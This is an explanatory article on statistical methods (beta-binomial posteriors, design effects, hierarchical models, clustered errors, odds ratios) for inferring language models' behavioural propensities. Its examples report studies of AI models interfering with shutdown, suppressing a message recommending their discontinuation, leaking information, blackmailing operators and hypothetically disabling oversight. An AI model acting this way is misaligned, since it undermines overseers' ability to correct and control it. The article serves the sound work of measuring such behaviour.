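# Statistical procedures for inferring latent propensities of language models from behavioural data

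## What a latent propensity is and how behaviour bears on it

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes how probable each possible continuation is, and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour on different runs. Developers also connect models to tools, which let a continuation send an email or delete a file. A model's propensity is what it tends to do in a class of situations, whereas its capability is what it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to delete a memo that recommends switching it off, but almost never do so. Researchers cannot observe this tendency directly, so they infer it from repeated trials. A trial is one run on one prompt or scenario, scored for whether the behaviour occurred.

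The distinction between capability and propensity matters for ordinary performance as well as for safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but systematically favours one gender or age group. Its assignments are unfair or inefficient even though it could produce the best ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also makes this distinction. A summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a dangerous capability and lawlessness as an example of a dangerous propensity.

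Definitions of "propensity" vary a little. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use the word for what a system tends to do, and prefer it to "alignment" because it is less loaded. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a personal essay by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), defines it as what models "will try to do". Unlike "tend", "try" implies an aim behind the behaviour, and much of the disagreement in this field is about whether to assume one.

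*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 environments, which are constructed scenarios that give a model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning autonomous action that violates norms or human intentions. In a scenario where the model handles a company's email, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in an unsanctioned way in 3,180 of 3,590 trials. In two other scenarios with the same email assistant, where it could leak information to outsiders, it did so in one of 2,944 trials.

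The figures of 89% and 0.03% are observed rates of unsanctioned behaviour, not the model's propensity for it. Each is a count divided by the number of trials in a scenario that somebody wrote. A propensity is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe but infer from its assumed effect on what they can observe, as a teacher infers ability in arithmetic from test marks. The inference can go wrong because a trial doesn't separate propensity from capability. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that in two of their environments, some of the trials scored as unsanctioned may come from a model's confusion about the task. A rate of zero can likewise result from a low propensity or from a failure to recognise the opportunity.

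### One low rate, two explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues use shutdown to illustrate how an observed rate differs from a latent variable. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model and counts how often each interferes with a procedure that shuts it down. One version interferes far less than the others. It may have a weak propensity for self-preservation, or a weak propensity for interfering with any process humans have set up, whatever the process does to the model. The developer can't tell which from shutdown trials, because a shutdown procedure is a human-made process that also threatens the model.

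Other situations can distinguish between the two explanations. In one of the study's environments, an assistant picks out the workplace messages that a chief executive ought to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. This environment would suit the purpose because it contains a threat but no shutdown procedure to obstruct, though the paper doesn't use it this way. An invented example of the opposite case is a nightly job that deletes log files the model needs for its task. The job is a human-made process, but it poses no threat to the model.

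| Situation | If self-preservation is weak | If the tendency to interfere with human procedures is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown procedure | Rarely interferes | Rarely interferes |
| Message recommending discontinuation | Rarely suppresses it | May suppress it as often as other models do |
| Nightly job that deletes useful files | May interfere as often as other models do | Rarely interferes |

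A developer who took the low shutdown rate as a sign of weak self-preservation would trust the model with the messages, perhaps wrongly. The middle row of the table discriminates between the explanations only if the model doesn't treat the sorting of messages as a human procedure in its own right. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which keeps the shutdown but varies whether interference could change the outcome. A model that interferes to survive should do so less when interference can't change the outcome.

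### The statistical tools

The usual starting point is to treat each trial as the toss of a weighted coin. The coin lands on "interferes" with some unknown probability p, the same in every trial, and no toss affects another. Say that a model interferes in 2 of 20 trials. The likelihood is the probability of that result, viewed as a function of p:

190 × p² × (1 − p)¹⁸

The factor 190 is the number of ways to place two interferences among twenty trials. The likelihood is 0.285 at p = 0.1, 0.028 at p = 0.3, and 0.0002 at p = 0.5. So the data are about ten times as probable if p is 0.1 as if it is 0.3. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product over trials into a sum. Each trial adds log p if the behaviour occurred and log(1 − p) if it didn't.

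Statistical models in this field usually express p through its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For p = 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are about −2.2. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, whatever the starting value. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale to percentage points because percentage points can obscure large relative changes in rare behaviour. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first increases the odds about fivefold and the second by about a sixth. Rises from 1% to 2%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% are all roughly equal on the log-odds scale.

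The likelihood shows how well each value of p fits the data, but not how probable each value is. To get those probabilities, the researcher also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over p from before the trials. Suppose the only candidates are 0.1 and 0.3, and the prior gives each a probability of 50%. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution after the trials. In this case it is 91% for 0.1 and 9% for 0.3. If the researcher had initially thought 0.3 was ten times as probable as 0.1, the posterior would be close to even.

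If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start, 2 interferences in 20 trials give a posterior mean of about 14%. The middle 95% of the posterior, called a 95% credible interval, runs from about 3% to 30%. Given the coin-toss model and the prior, p lies inside this interval with 95% probability. With 20 interferences in 200 trials, the interval narrows to roughly 7% to 15%. Järviniemi and colleagues report their effects as posterior means with 95% intervals that leave equal probability on either side, starting from a prior they describe as uninformative.

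The same arithmetic applies to the shutdown problem. Suppose weak self-preservation and a weak tendency to interfere with human procedures both imply that the model interferes with shutdown in 10% of trials. Any observed count then has the same likelihood under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior however many trials are run. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. More shutdown trials narrow the interval around p but don't help explain why p is low.

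In the message scenario, suppose that a model with weak self-preservation would suppress the message in 5% of trials, that a model which merely leaves procedures alone would do so in 30%, and that the model under study does so in 3 of 10. That result is about 25 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so even prior odds give that hypothesis a posterior probability of 96%. Ten trials in which the hypotheses predict different behaviour are more informative than millions in which they predict the same behaviour. But the 5% and the 30% have to come from some theory of how strongly self-preservation affects behaviour, and such theories are scarce.

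### Four quantities under one name

Researchers use the word "propensity" for at least four different unknowns, so people arguing about a model's propensities can easily be disagreeing about which one they mean.

The simplest kind of latent propensity is the share of trials in which a behaviour would occur if one ran the model indefinitely on a stated set of prompts. This rate is latent only in that a finite number of trials leaves it uncertain, and it depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a single aggregate figure changes with the mix of situations in a benchmark, and that it mixes propensity with capability when some situations are harder than others.

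A researcher can instead estimate a sensitivity, meaning how much the log-odds of the behaviour change when one feature of the situation changes. Two models might each interfere with shutdown in 10% of trials, half of which include a threat to replace the model. The first interferes in 10% of trials with or without the threat. The second interferes in 2% of trials without the threat and 18% with it, an elevenfold rise in the odds. Their overall rates are identical, but only the second model's behaviour seems to depend on the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues, who use regression to estimate such effects for 12 features, have another reason to prefer sensitivities. A long search for a prompt that produces shutdown resistance may succeed simply because crafted prompts can make models do almost anything. Comparing trials with and without the threat helps to distinguish this susceptibility to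 prompts from self-preservation.

Researchers who place a model on a trait scale want a number that carries over from one set of questions to another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity such as risk aversion as a position on a line, and assign each question a range of acceptable positions. Romero and colleagues extend the approach from four traits to 28, including conformity and need for power, nearly all taken from research on people. They concede that some of the distinctions they borrow, such as the one between valuing power and needing it, may not hold for artificial systems.

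Finally, the unknown may be a preference or a belief that explains the model's choices. A model that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown may have no preference for staying on, or it may believe that the shutdown will fail anyway. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single latent variable from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. They find that it is a useful predictor for highly capable models.

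### Behaviourist and motivational readings

Researchers can compute all four quantities and still disagree about what they have measured. On a behaviourist reading, a propensity is a pattern in behaviour. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) develop this reading most carefully in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They define a character trait measure as a function that takes a set of prompts with the model's responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers, and they treat the trait as that score. Since prompts and responses both vary, the score has a distribution, and a model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that its mean squared deviation from the score is small. The consistency condition keeps a program that answers at random from being credited with a trait by luck. In one experiment they drew 100 yes-or-no questions, took the percentage of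 answers hostile to LGBTQ people, and repeated the draw 100 times. GPT-4 had the lowest scores and the narrowest spread.

Intention can also be defined in terms of behaviour. Ward and colleagues count a model as intending an outcome if it changes its response once the prompt guarantees that outcome anyway. For example, a model tells a user who reports a heart attack to call an ambulance, but recommends aspirin instead if the user adds that an ambulance is on its way. By this test, the model intended its first response to get an ambulance called. Measured intention can differ from how often a model makes a choice. Two of the Llama chat models typically chose the unethical option whether or not their goal required it, so they have a high rate of unethical choices but little measured intention to reach a goal by unethical means.

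One reason to stop there is caution. Ward and colleagues want to describe models in everyday words without undue anthropomorphism, and researchers can report a score over stated prompts without taking a view of what goes on inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that people can explain an animal's behaviour by its drives because they are fairly sure what those drives are (mostly feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), while researchers still dispute which drives language models have, if any. But every conclusion is then tied to the chosen test. Ward and colleagues accept that whether their results show belief or intention in a meaningful sense depends on the behavioural definition one adopts.

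On the motivational reading, behaviour is evidence of the fairly stable set of drives and priorities that produces it, some of which give way to others under pressure. The main reason to infer these motivations is to predict behaviour beyond the tested situations. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever earns a high score, selects for behaviour regardless of motive. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that several quite different motivations would all produce high-scoring behaviour. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three models that can behave identically in training: one that wants the score, one that wants power later and cooperates for now, and one with a jumble of habits that happened to score well. Once in use, the power-seeking model might disable its oversight, while the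 model with the jumble of habits is unlikely to carry out any competent plan of that sort.

This is a good argument that motives would matter if models had stable ones, but it isn't evidence that they do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares a model that has only been through its first stage of training to an author who has to model the psychology of many characters. If the comparison is apt, a drive inferred under one prompt may belong to the character that prompt elicits, and may be absent under another prompt. More mundane explanations also need to be excluded. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. If conflict between the model's goals and its operators' makes deletion more frequent, the conflict may be giving the model a reason to delete,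 or it may only be making the opportunity more noticeable.

Järviniemi and colleagues take a position between the readings. They want to infer latent properties such as self-preservation, but they describe their own method as behaviourist because it contains no explicit account of what a model believes about its situation or which outcomes it acts towards. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* argues that the field lacks such an account, and proposes to judge one by how accurately it predicts behaviour in environments held back from the analysis. A committed behaviourist could accept that standard, which would justify ascribing weak self-preservation to a model if the ascription predicted the results of the message trials better than the shutdown rate alone.

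## Estimating a rate from repeated trials on many prompts

The simplest of the four quantities is the rate of a behaviour on a stated set of prompts. For a single prompt, the coin-toss model easily gives a usable estimate. Estimating the rate across several prompts is harder because a language model may show the behaviour almost every time on one prompt and almost never on another, so the trials are not like repeated tosses of one coin.

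### A single prompt

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in k of n trials. Up to a constant factor, the likelihood is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A convenient prior for p is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two gives

pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

which is the density of another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). So the researcher only has to add the occurrences to a and the non-occurrences to b. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n), as if there had been a + b earlier trials, a of which showed the behaviour. The prior that makes every value of p equally probable is Beta(1, 1). For 2 occurrences in 20 trials it leads to Beta(3, 19), whose mean of 3/22 is the 14% given earlier.

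Statisticians call this combination a beta-binomial model. *Don't Pass@k* proposes posterior estimates of this kind for benchmark scores and shows that, under a uniform prior, they rank language models in the same order as plain averages. The benefit of using them is a measure of uncertainty.

Safety researchers often see no occurrences. Suppose a model never deletes a protected file in 600 trials. Under the uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 601), and the probability that p exceeds some value u is (1 − u)⁶⁰¹. Setting this to 5% gives u = 0.50%, so p lies below 0.5% with 95% probability. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also common and has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the researcher works with p or its log-odds. It gives a posterior of Beta(0.5, 600.5) and a 95% upper bound of 0.32%.

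The bounds differ because the priors differ near zero. The uniform prior assigns 1% probability to rates below 1%, and the Jeffreys prior assigns about 6%. More trials don't remove the difference as long as the count stays at zero, since the bounds are roughly 3.0/n and 1.9/n for any large n. But with 60 occurrences in 600 trials, both priors give a posterior mean of 10.1%. The choice of prior matters most when the count is zero, which is the result safety researchers most want to report. Neither bound shows how far below it the true rate lies, and estimating that is a separate extrapolation problem.

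### Why the usual error bars fail for rare behaviour

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent trials is approximately normally distributed. The 95% interval is then the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed rate used for p.

If the observed rate is zero, so is the standard error. For 0 occurrences in 600 trials, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. For one occurrence, it runs from −0.2% to 0.5%, although a rate cannot be negative. In any sample of 14 or more trials, one to three occurrences put the lower limit below zero. The quality of the approximation depends on the number of occurrences, so it can be poor even in a very large evaluation if the behaviour is rare.

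Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 trials, and less often with smaller samples. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data and records how much the estimate varies, were also too narrow. Beta posteriors did well, as did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula that gives 0% to 0.64% for 0 in 600.

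The good result for beta posteriors is less impressive because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. This match guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that didn't match the prior, and found that Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard method.

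The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over rates that are mostly far from zero, and it is much larger for rare behaviour. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 600 trials contains no occurrence about 55% of the time, and the standard formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 45% of the time. This makes the standard formula unsuitable for rare behaviour, and the replacement takes one line of code.

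### Fifty samples of one prompt are not fifty prompts

Rerunning a prompt takes less effort than writing a new one, so researchers tend to have many samples of few prompts. Suppose 20 prompts are sampled 50 times each, and the behaviour occurs in 100 of the 1,000 trials. Treating the trials as independent gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%.

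This is far too narrow if the rate differs between prompts. The relevant quantity is the within-prompt correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance of a single trial that comes from differences between prompts. It is zero if every prompt has the same rate, and one if the model always shows the behaviour on some prompts and never on the rest. If each trial has variance v, two trials on the same prompt have covariance ρv. Adding up the variances and covariances for m trials on one prompt, then dividing by m², gives

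(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3 it is 15.7, so the 1,000 trials give about as much precision as 64 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √15.7, from 0.95 to 3.8 points, and the interval becomes roughly 3% to 17%.

If the prompt rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 43% of prompts have a rate below 1%, while about one in 20 has a rate above 50%. A set of 20 prompts will contain one of these high-rate prompts on average, but some sets will contain none and others three. The set's overall rate depends heavily on how many it contains, and repeatedly sampling the same prompts cannot correct for this.

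| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total trials | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 300.7 | 67 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Spreading the original 1,000 trials over 200 prompts cuts the standard error by more than half, whereas taking twenty times as many samples on the same 20 prompts hardly reduces it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar case, in which the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the correlation between trials on the same question is one third. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, asking it six times reduces it by five ninths, and no number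 of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Always taking the most probable continuation removes the randomness from a model's output, but it doesn't avoid the problem either. In one of Miller's examples, it turns each question's probability of success into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. This method also changes the behaviour under study, which is a more serious objection when the aim is to learn what a model tends to do in ordinary use.

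Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts the spread of real scores. The grade-school mathematics problems in the test were generated from templates by changing names and numbers, so they were grouped by template rather than by repeated prompt. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

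The textbook formula predicted the direction of this increase but underestimated its size by 13% to 21%, because the sample of 100 templates included much of a small pool and so varied less than the formula assumes. After Qiu corrected for the pool's size, the formula predicted a 3.49-fold increase for ten templates, close to the measured 3.52. The correlation varied between benchmarks, from 0.74 for problems from the same mathematics template to about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. A researcher therefore can't use a value from an unrelated test, and the 0.3 in the example above is only an illustration.

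The corrected standard error measures uncertainty about the rate across prompts in general, treating the 20 as a sample. If the developer wants the rate on exactly those 20 prompts, differences between them do not add to the error, and the standard error is about 0.8 points, slightly less than the naive figure. Either rate is legitimate to estimate, but safety questions are nearly always about prompts that nobody has written yet, so they usually need the corrected standard error.

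The earlier upper bound of 0.5% therefore looks optimistic. Suppose the 600 trials without an occurrence were 50 samples from each of 12 prompts. If the prompt rates follow a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.3 between trials on the same prompt, the upper bound on the average rate is about 3%. If the model either always or never shows the behaviour on a given prompt, there are effectively only 12 observations and the bound is about 21%. We can't use the data to choose between these figures, because when all the counts are zero they contain no information about how much prompts differ.

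### From separate estimates to partial pooling

Estimating a separate rate for each prompt preserves the differences between prompts. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for refusals in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o mini the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and compared the results after 10 and after 50 samples of each. They used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each request's refusal rate, which reflects a weak expectation that the model refuses a given request nearly always or nearly never. They then calculated the posterior probability that each rate exceeds 95%, and combined the 100 probabilities into a distribution over the number of requests with refusal rates above 95%.

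When the model always took its most probable continuation, it refused 98 of the 100 requests. With ordinary random sampling and 50 samples per request, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. The two figures are compatible because a request that the model refuses in 80% of random samples may well draw a refusal without randomness, even though random sampling gives one user in five an answer. Judging by the posterior for the lowest refusal rate, there was at least one request that the model almost never refused. The lowest rate matters more for safety than the average, since a person who wants a harmful answer can look for the request that works.

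The results after ten samples show a weakness of estimating each request's rate separately: the posterior leaned towards smaller numbers of reliably refused requests. Ten refusals in ten trials leave only about a 70% probability that the rate exceeds 95%. So if the model had refused all 100 requests all ten times, the expected number with rates above 95% would still be only about 70. Most people would find that absurd, since 1,000 refusals in a row suggest a model that nearly always refuses requests of this kind. The calculation can't reflect this because the results on 99 requests don't affect the estimate for the hundredth.

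The method also treats the set of prompts as fixed. In a second experiment, Longjohn and colleagues used a language model as a judge to compare two models' answers to 80 prompts, and found that the first model's answer won with an average probability between 51% and 53%. This interval applies only to those 80 prompts. If the winning probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of prompts alone would add a standard error of about 3 points. An interval for new prompts would then run from roughly 46% to 58%, so it would no longer be clear which model wins more often.

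A hierarchical model deals with both problems by estimating the distribution from which the prompt rates come. For prompt i, with kᵢ occurrences in nᵢ trials, it assumes

kᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

where "~" means "has the distribution". The log-odds of a typical prompt is μ, and σ measures how much prompts differ. The researcher puts priors on both and estimates them together with all the pᵢ. If σ were zero, every prompt would share one rate and the analysis would reduce to a single coin. If σ were extremely large, each prompt would stand alone. For values in between, the model draws each prompt's estimate towards the common average, more strongly when the prompt has few trials. This is partial pooling.

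A beta distribution with fixed parameters gives the simplest example of the pull toward the common average. Suppose prompt rates follow Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. A prompt with 0 occurrences in 20 trials then has a posterior mean of 1/30, or 3.3%, and one with 10 occurrences in 20 trials has a posterior mean of 11/30, or 37%. Both estimates give the prompt's own data a weight of two thirds and the common average a weight of one third. With 0 occurrences in 200 trials, the posterior mean falls to 0.5%.

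Estimates move less towards the overall mean when prompts differ more. Beta(1, 9) corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of about 0.09. With the same 10% mean but a correlation of 0.3, 0 in 20 gives a posterior mean of 1.0% instead of 3.3%, because rates near zero are more common in that distribution. A full hierarchical model estimates the spread from the data and accounts for uncertainty about the spread in every estimate. In the imaginary case of 1,000 refusals in a row, it would estimate high refusal rates throughout, and its probability of refusal for each request would rise well above 70%.

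Partial pooling assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the researcher has no reason to expect a higher rate on one prompt than on another. This is reasonable for 20 paraphrases of one request, but not if half the prompts threaten the model with replacement, in which case the statistical model should include the threat as a predictor.

Pulling a scenario's estimated rate towards an average can mislead. In the email scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 89% and 0.03%. The midpoint of these rates on the log-odds scale is about 5%, which describes none of the scenarios. The estimate for a new scenario with ten trials would be pulled towards a meaningless average, although a large estimated σ would keep the pull weak.

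A developer can also report either the median prompt's rate or the average rate over prompts, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that the log-odds of the behaviour are normally distributed across prompts, with μ = −4 and σ = 2. The median prompt has a rate of 1.8%, but the average is 6.8%, because a minority of prompts with high rates produces most of the occurrences. A developer who converts μ back into a percentage and reports it as the overall rate understates how often the behaviour will occur by a factor of almost four.

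### Hierarchical models in practice

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from UK AISI, is the most developed version of this approach for AI evaluations. It extends the two-level model to runs within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains, with optional predictors such as the language model's reasoning effort. The accompanying software fits these models to logs from Inspect, UK AISI's program for running evaluations. The examples concern correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any binary outcome.

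In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior means were 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores. That is better if coding and reasoning matter equally, but a researcher could also choose to weight the domains equally without a hierarchical model, by averaging the two scores.

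Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars were much narrower than theirs and would encourage overconfidence, but this example doesn't support the point. They compare conventional bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals, which are nearly twice as wide by definition. An ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning, so the two methods practically agree, as expected with thousands of questions in each domain.

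Luettgau and colleagues' prior gives 95% probability to a spread between domains of less than about 0.2 in log-odds, while the two observed scores are about 1.8 apart. There is enough data here to outweigh the prior. With only 20 questions per domain, the same prior would pull the estimates to within a few percentage points of each other, even if the observed scores were still 47% and 84%. They describe their priors as mildly informative and recommend simulating data from a prior before using it, which would be a good way to catch this problem.

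The third example is closer to a typical propensity study. Four models attempted tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with only ten runs per task. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *HiBayES*, reports that success rates clustered at two extremes, since models solved some tasks every time and others never. A beta-binomial regression, which lets rates vary more than the predictors can explain, fitted these data better than an ordinary binomial one. Rates of unsanctioned behaviour often cluster in the same way, and a regression that leaves out the extra variation will give intervals that are too narrow.

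*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares four methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and one agentic benchmark. The methods are simple intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related items, and hierarchical Bayesian regression. The two methods that ignored groups gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they aren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for groups, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

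This is useful evidence for anyone with ten runs per task, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. A prior that held every effect close to zero would give very stable estimates however little data there were. Nobody knows the true effect on a real benchmark, so the comparison can't fully distinguish sensible pooling from a strong prior.

### The case for clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors are a simpler way to handle the same problem, and they require no prior, no estimate of ρ and no assumption about the distribution of prompt rates. Miller recommended them for language model evaluations in 2024, borrowing from the social sciences. The clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of trials in the same group. When every prompt has the same number of samples, it nearly equals the standard deviation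 of the per-prompt rates divided by the square root of the number of prompts. In the example with 20 prompts, the expected standard deviation of the prompt rates is about 16.8 points, which gives a standard error of about 3.8 points.

On real data from Anthropic models, Miller found that the size of the correction varied widely between tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one for a reading test with several questions on each passage, 1.88 times for a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, and 1.10 times for another reading test.

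For estimating a single overall rate from a few hundred prompts, there is little reason to use a more elaborate method unless the behaviour is rare. Other researchers can check the simpler calculation in a spreadsheet, and it needs no prior, so nobody can accuse the author of choosing a convenient one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors from a table of items using only decades-old routines. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) favours hierarchical models in some settings, but notes that prior information can be hard to quantify and that these models are harder to fit than a bootstrap is to run.

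The bootstrap also has a grouped form, which is useful when the quantity of interest isn't a simple average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions. A cluster bootstrap resamples prompts and keeps all the trials of each chosen prompt. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the trials within each chosen prompt, which gives somewhat wider intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the hierarchical version for agents that operate software, resampling the scenarios, then the settings within a scenario, then the runs. It warns that resampling only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty.

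These methods work less well with few prompts. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors had too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, though the simulated data came from that same model. Qiu's results are stronger evidence because they come from real scores. The nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two code repositories, and never with one. Zero counts are also a problem for the bootstrap, because resampling a table of zeros produces only zeros. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests a fix that adds an artificial group to the data before resampling.

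When prompts are few, information about how much the rate varies between prompts has to come from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from separate questions or from earlier models' results on the same tasks, then widened the naive intervals by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the concentrated samples back to between 93% and 98%. A hierarchical model can use the same information to set a prior on σ. But a researcher who has sampled one prompt 1,000 times, and has no earlier data on similar prompts, learns nothing about σ from those trials. The hierarchical model's interval for prompts in general then depends almost entirely on its prior, so the next trial should be on a new prompt.

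## Measuring how behaviour responds to changes in the situation

A new prompt usually differs from the old ones in many ways at once, so if the rate of a behaviour changes, the researcher can't tell which difference caused it. A sensitivity is the effect of one feature on the log-odds of the behaviour. Estimating it requires trials in which that feature varies and everything else stays the same or varies at random. Järviniemi and colleagues built their study around such trials and treated overall rates as secondary.

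### Effects instead of rates

Their main reason is that, as with shutdown resistance, a long search for bad behaviour may succeed only because the model lacks adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand prompts crafted to mislead it. Suppose a researcher rewrites a scenario until a model dismisses a security alert about itself in 30% of trials. If the cause is weak robustness rather than a tendency to protect itself, the same amount of rewriting could have led it to dismiss an alert about the office printers.

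The explanations predict different responses to edits. If the model tends to protect itself, removing the threat should lower the rate of the behaviour in this and other scenarios. If the researcher merely happened to find a scenario that elicits the behaviour, removing the threat should affect the rate no more than changing other similarly prominent details, and it may raise the rate in some scenarios and lower it in others. A useful experiment therefore needs several scenarios and control edits unrelated to the model's interests.

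Rates are enough for some purposes. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* separates three claims about current safety training: that it reliably prevents egregious actions, that it sometimes fails for whatever reason, and that it fails for the reasons misalignment theorists have given. Anthropic's experiments in which models blackmailed their operators are strong evidence against the first claim, and one clear case would have been enough. They don't help decide between the other two, since a model playing a role could produce the same blackmail. A developer who wants to know how many incidents to expect also needs a rate, because the number of incidents can't be calculated from the effect of a change in the situation alone.

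### The case for odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues express each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of the behaviour. An alternative is the risk ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. Rises from 1% to 2%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, but their risk ratios are 2, 1.5 and 1.02.

The risk ratio is easier to understand than the odds ratio, but its possible range depends on the starting rate. As *Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes* points out, a risk ratio of 2 is impossible from a base of 60%, because the new rate would be 120%. The size of the effect also depends on which outcome the risk ratio is calculated for. If unsanctioned behaviour rises from 96% to 98%, its risk ratio is only 1.02, but acceptable behaviour falls from 4% to 2%, a risk ratio of one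 half. The corresponding odds ratios are about 2 and one half, which are reciprocals and so describe the same size of change. This is an advantage in a study where some models almost never misbehave in a scenario and others almost always do.

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates only when the behaviour is rare. Järviniemi and colleagues write that a 2:1 odds ratio loosely corresponds to a doubling of the rate, and UK AISI says much the same of a ratio of 1.5, but neither is true of common behaviour. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a trial in which 51% of people with a fever took a malaria test without a subsidy and 73.8% did so with one. The rate rose by a factor of 1.45 and the odds by a factor of 2.7. Similarly, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 5% to 7.3%, which is nearly 1.5 times as high, but it raises 21%, the overall rate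 of unsanctioned behaviour in the study, to only 28.5%, and 89% to only 92%.

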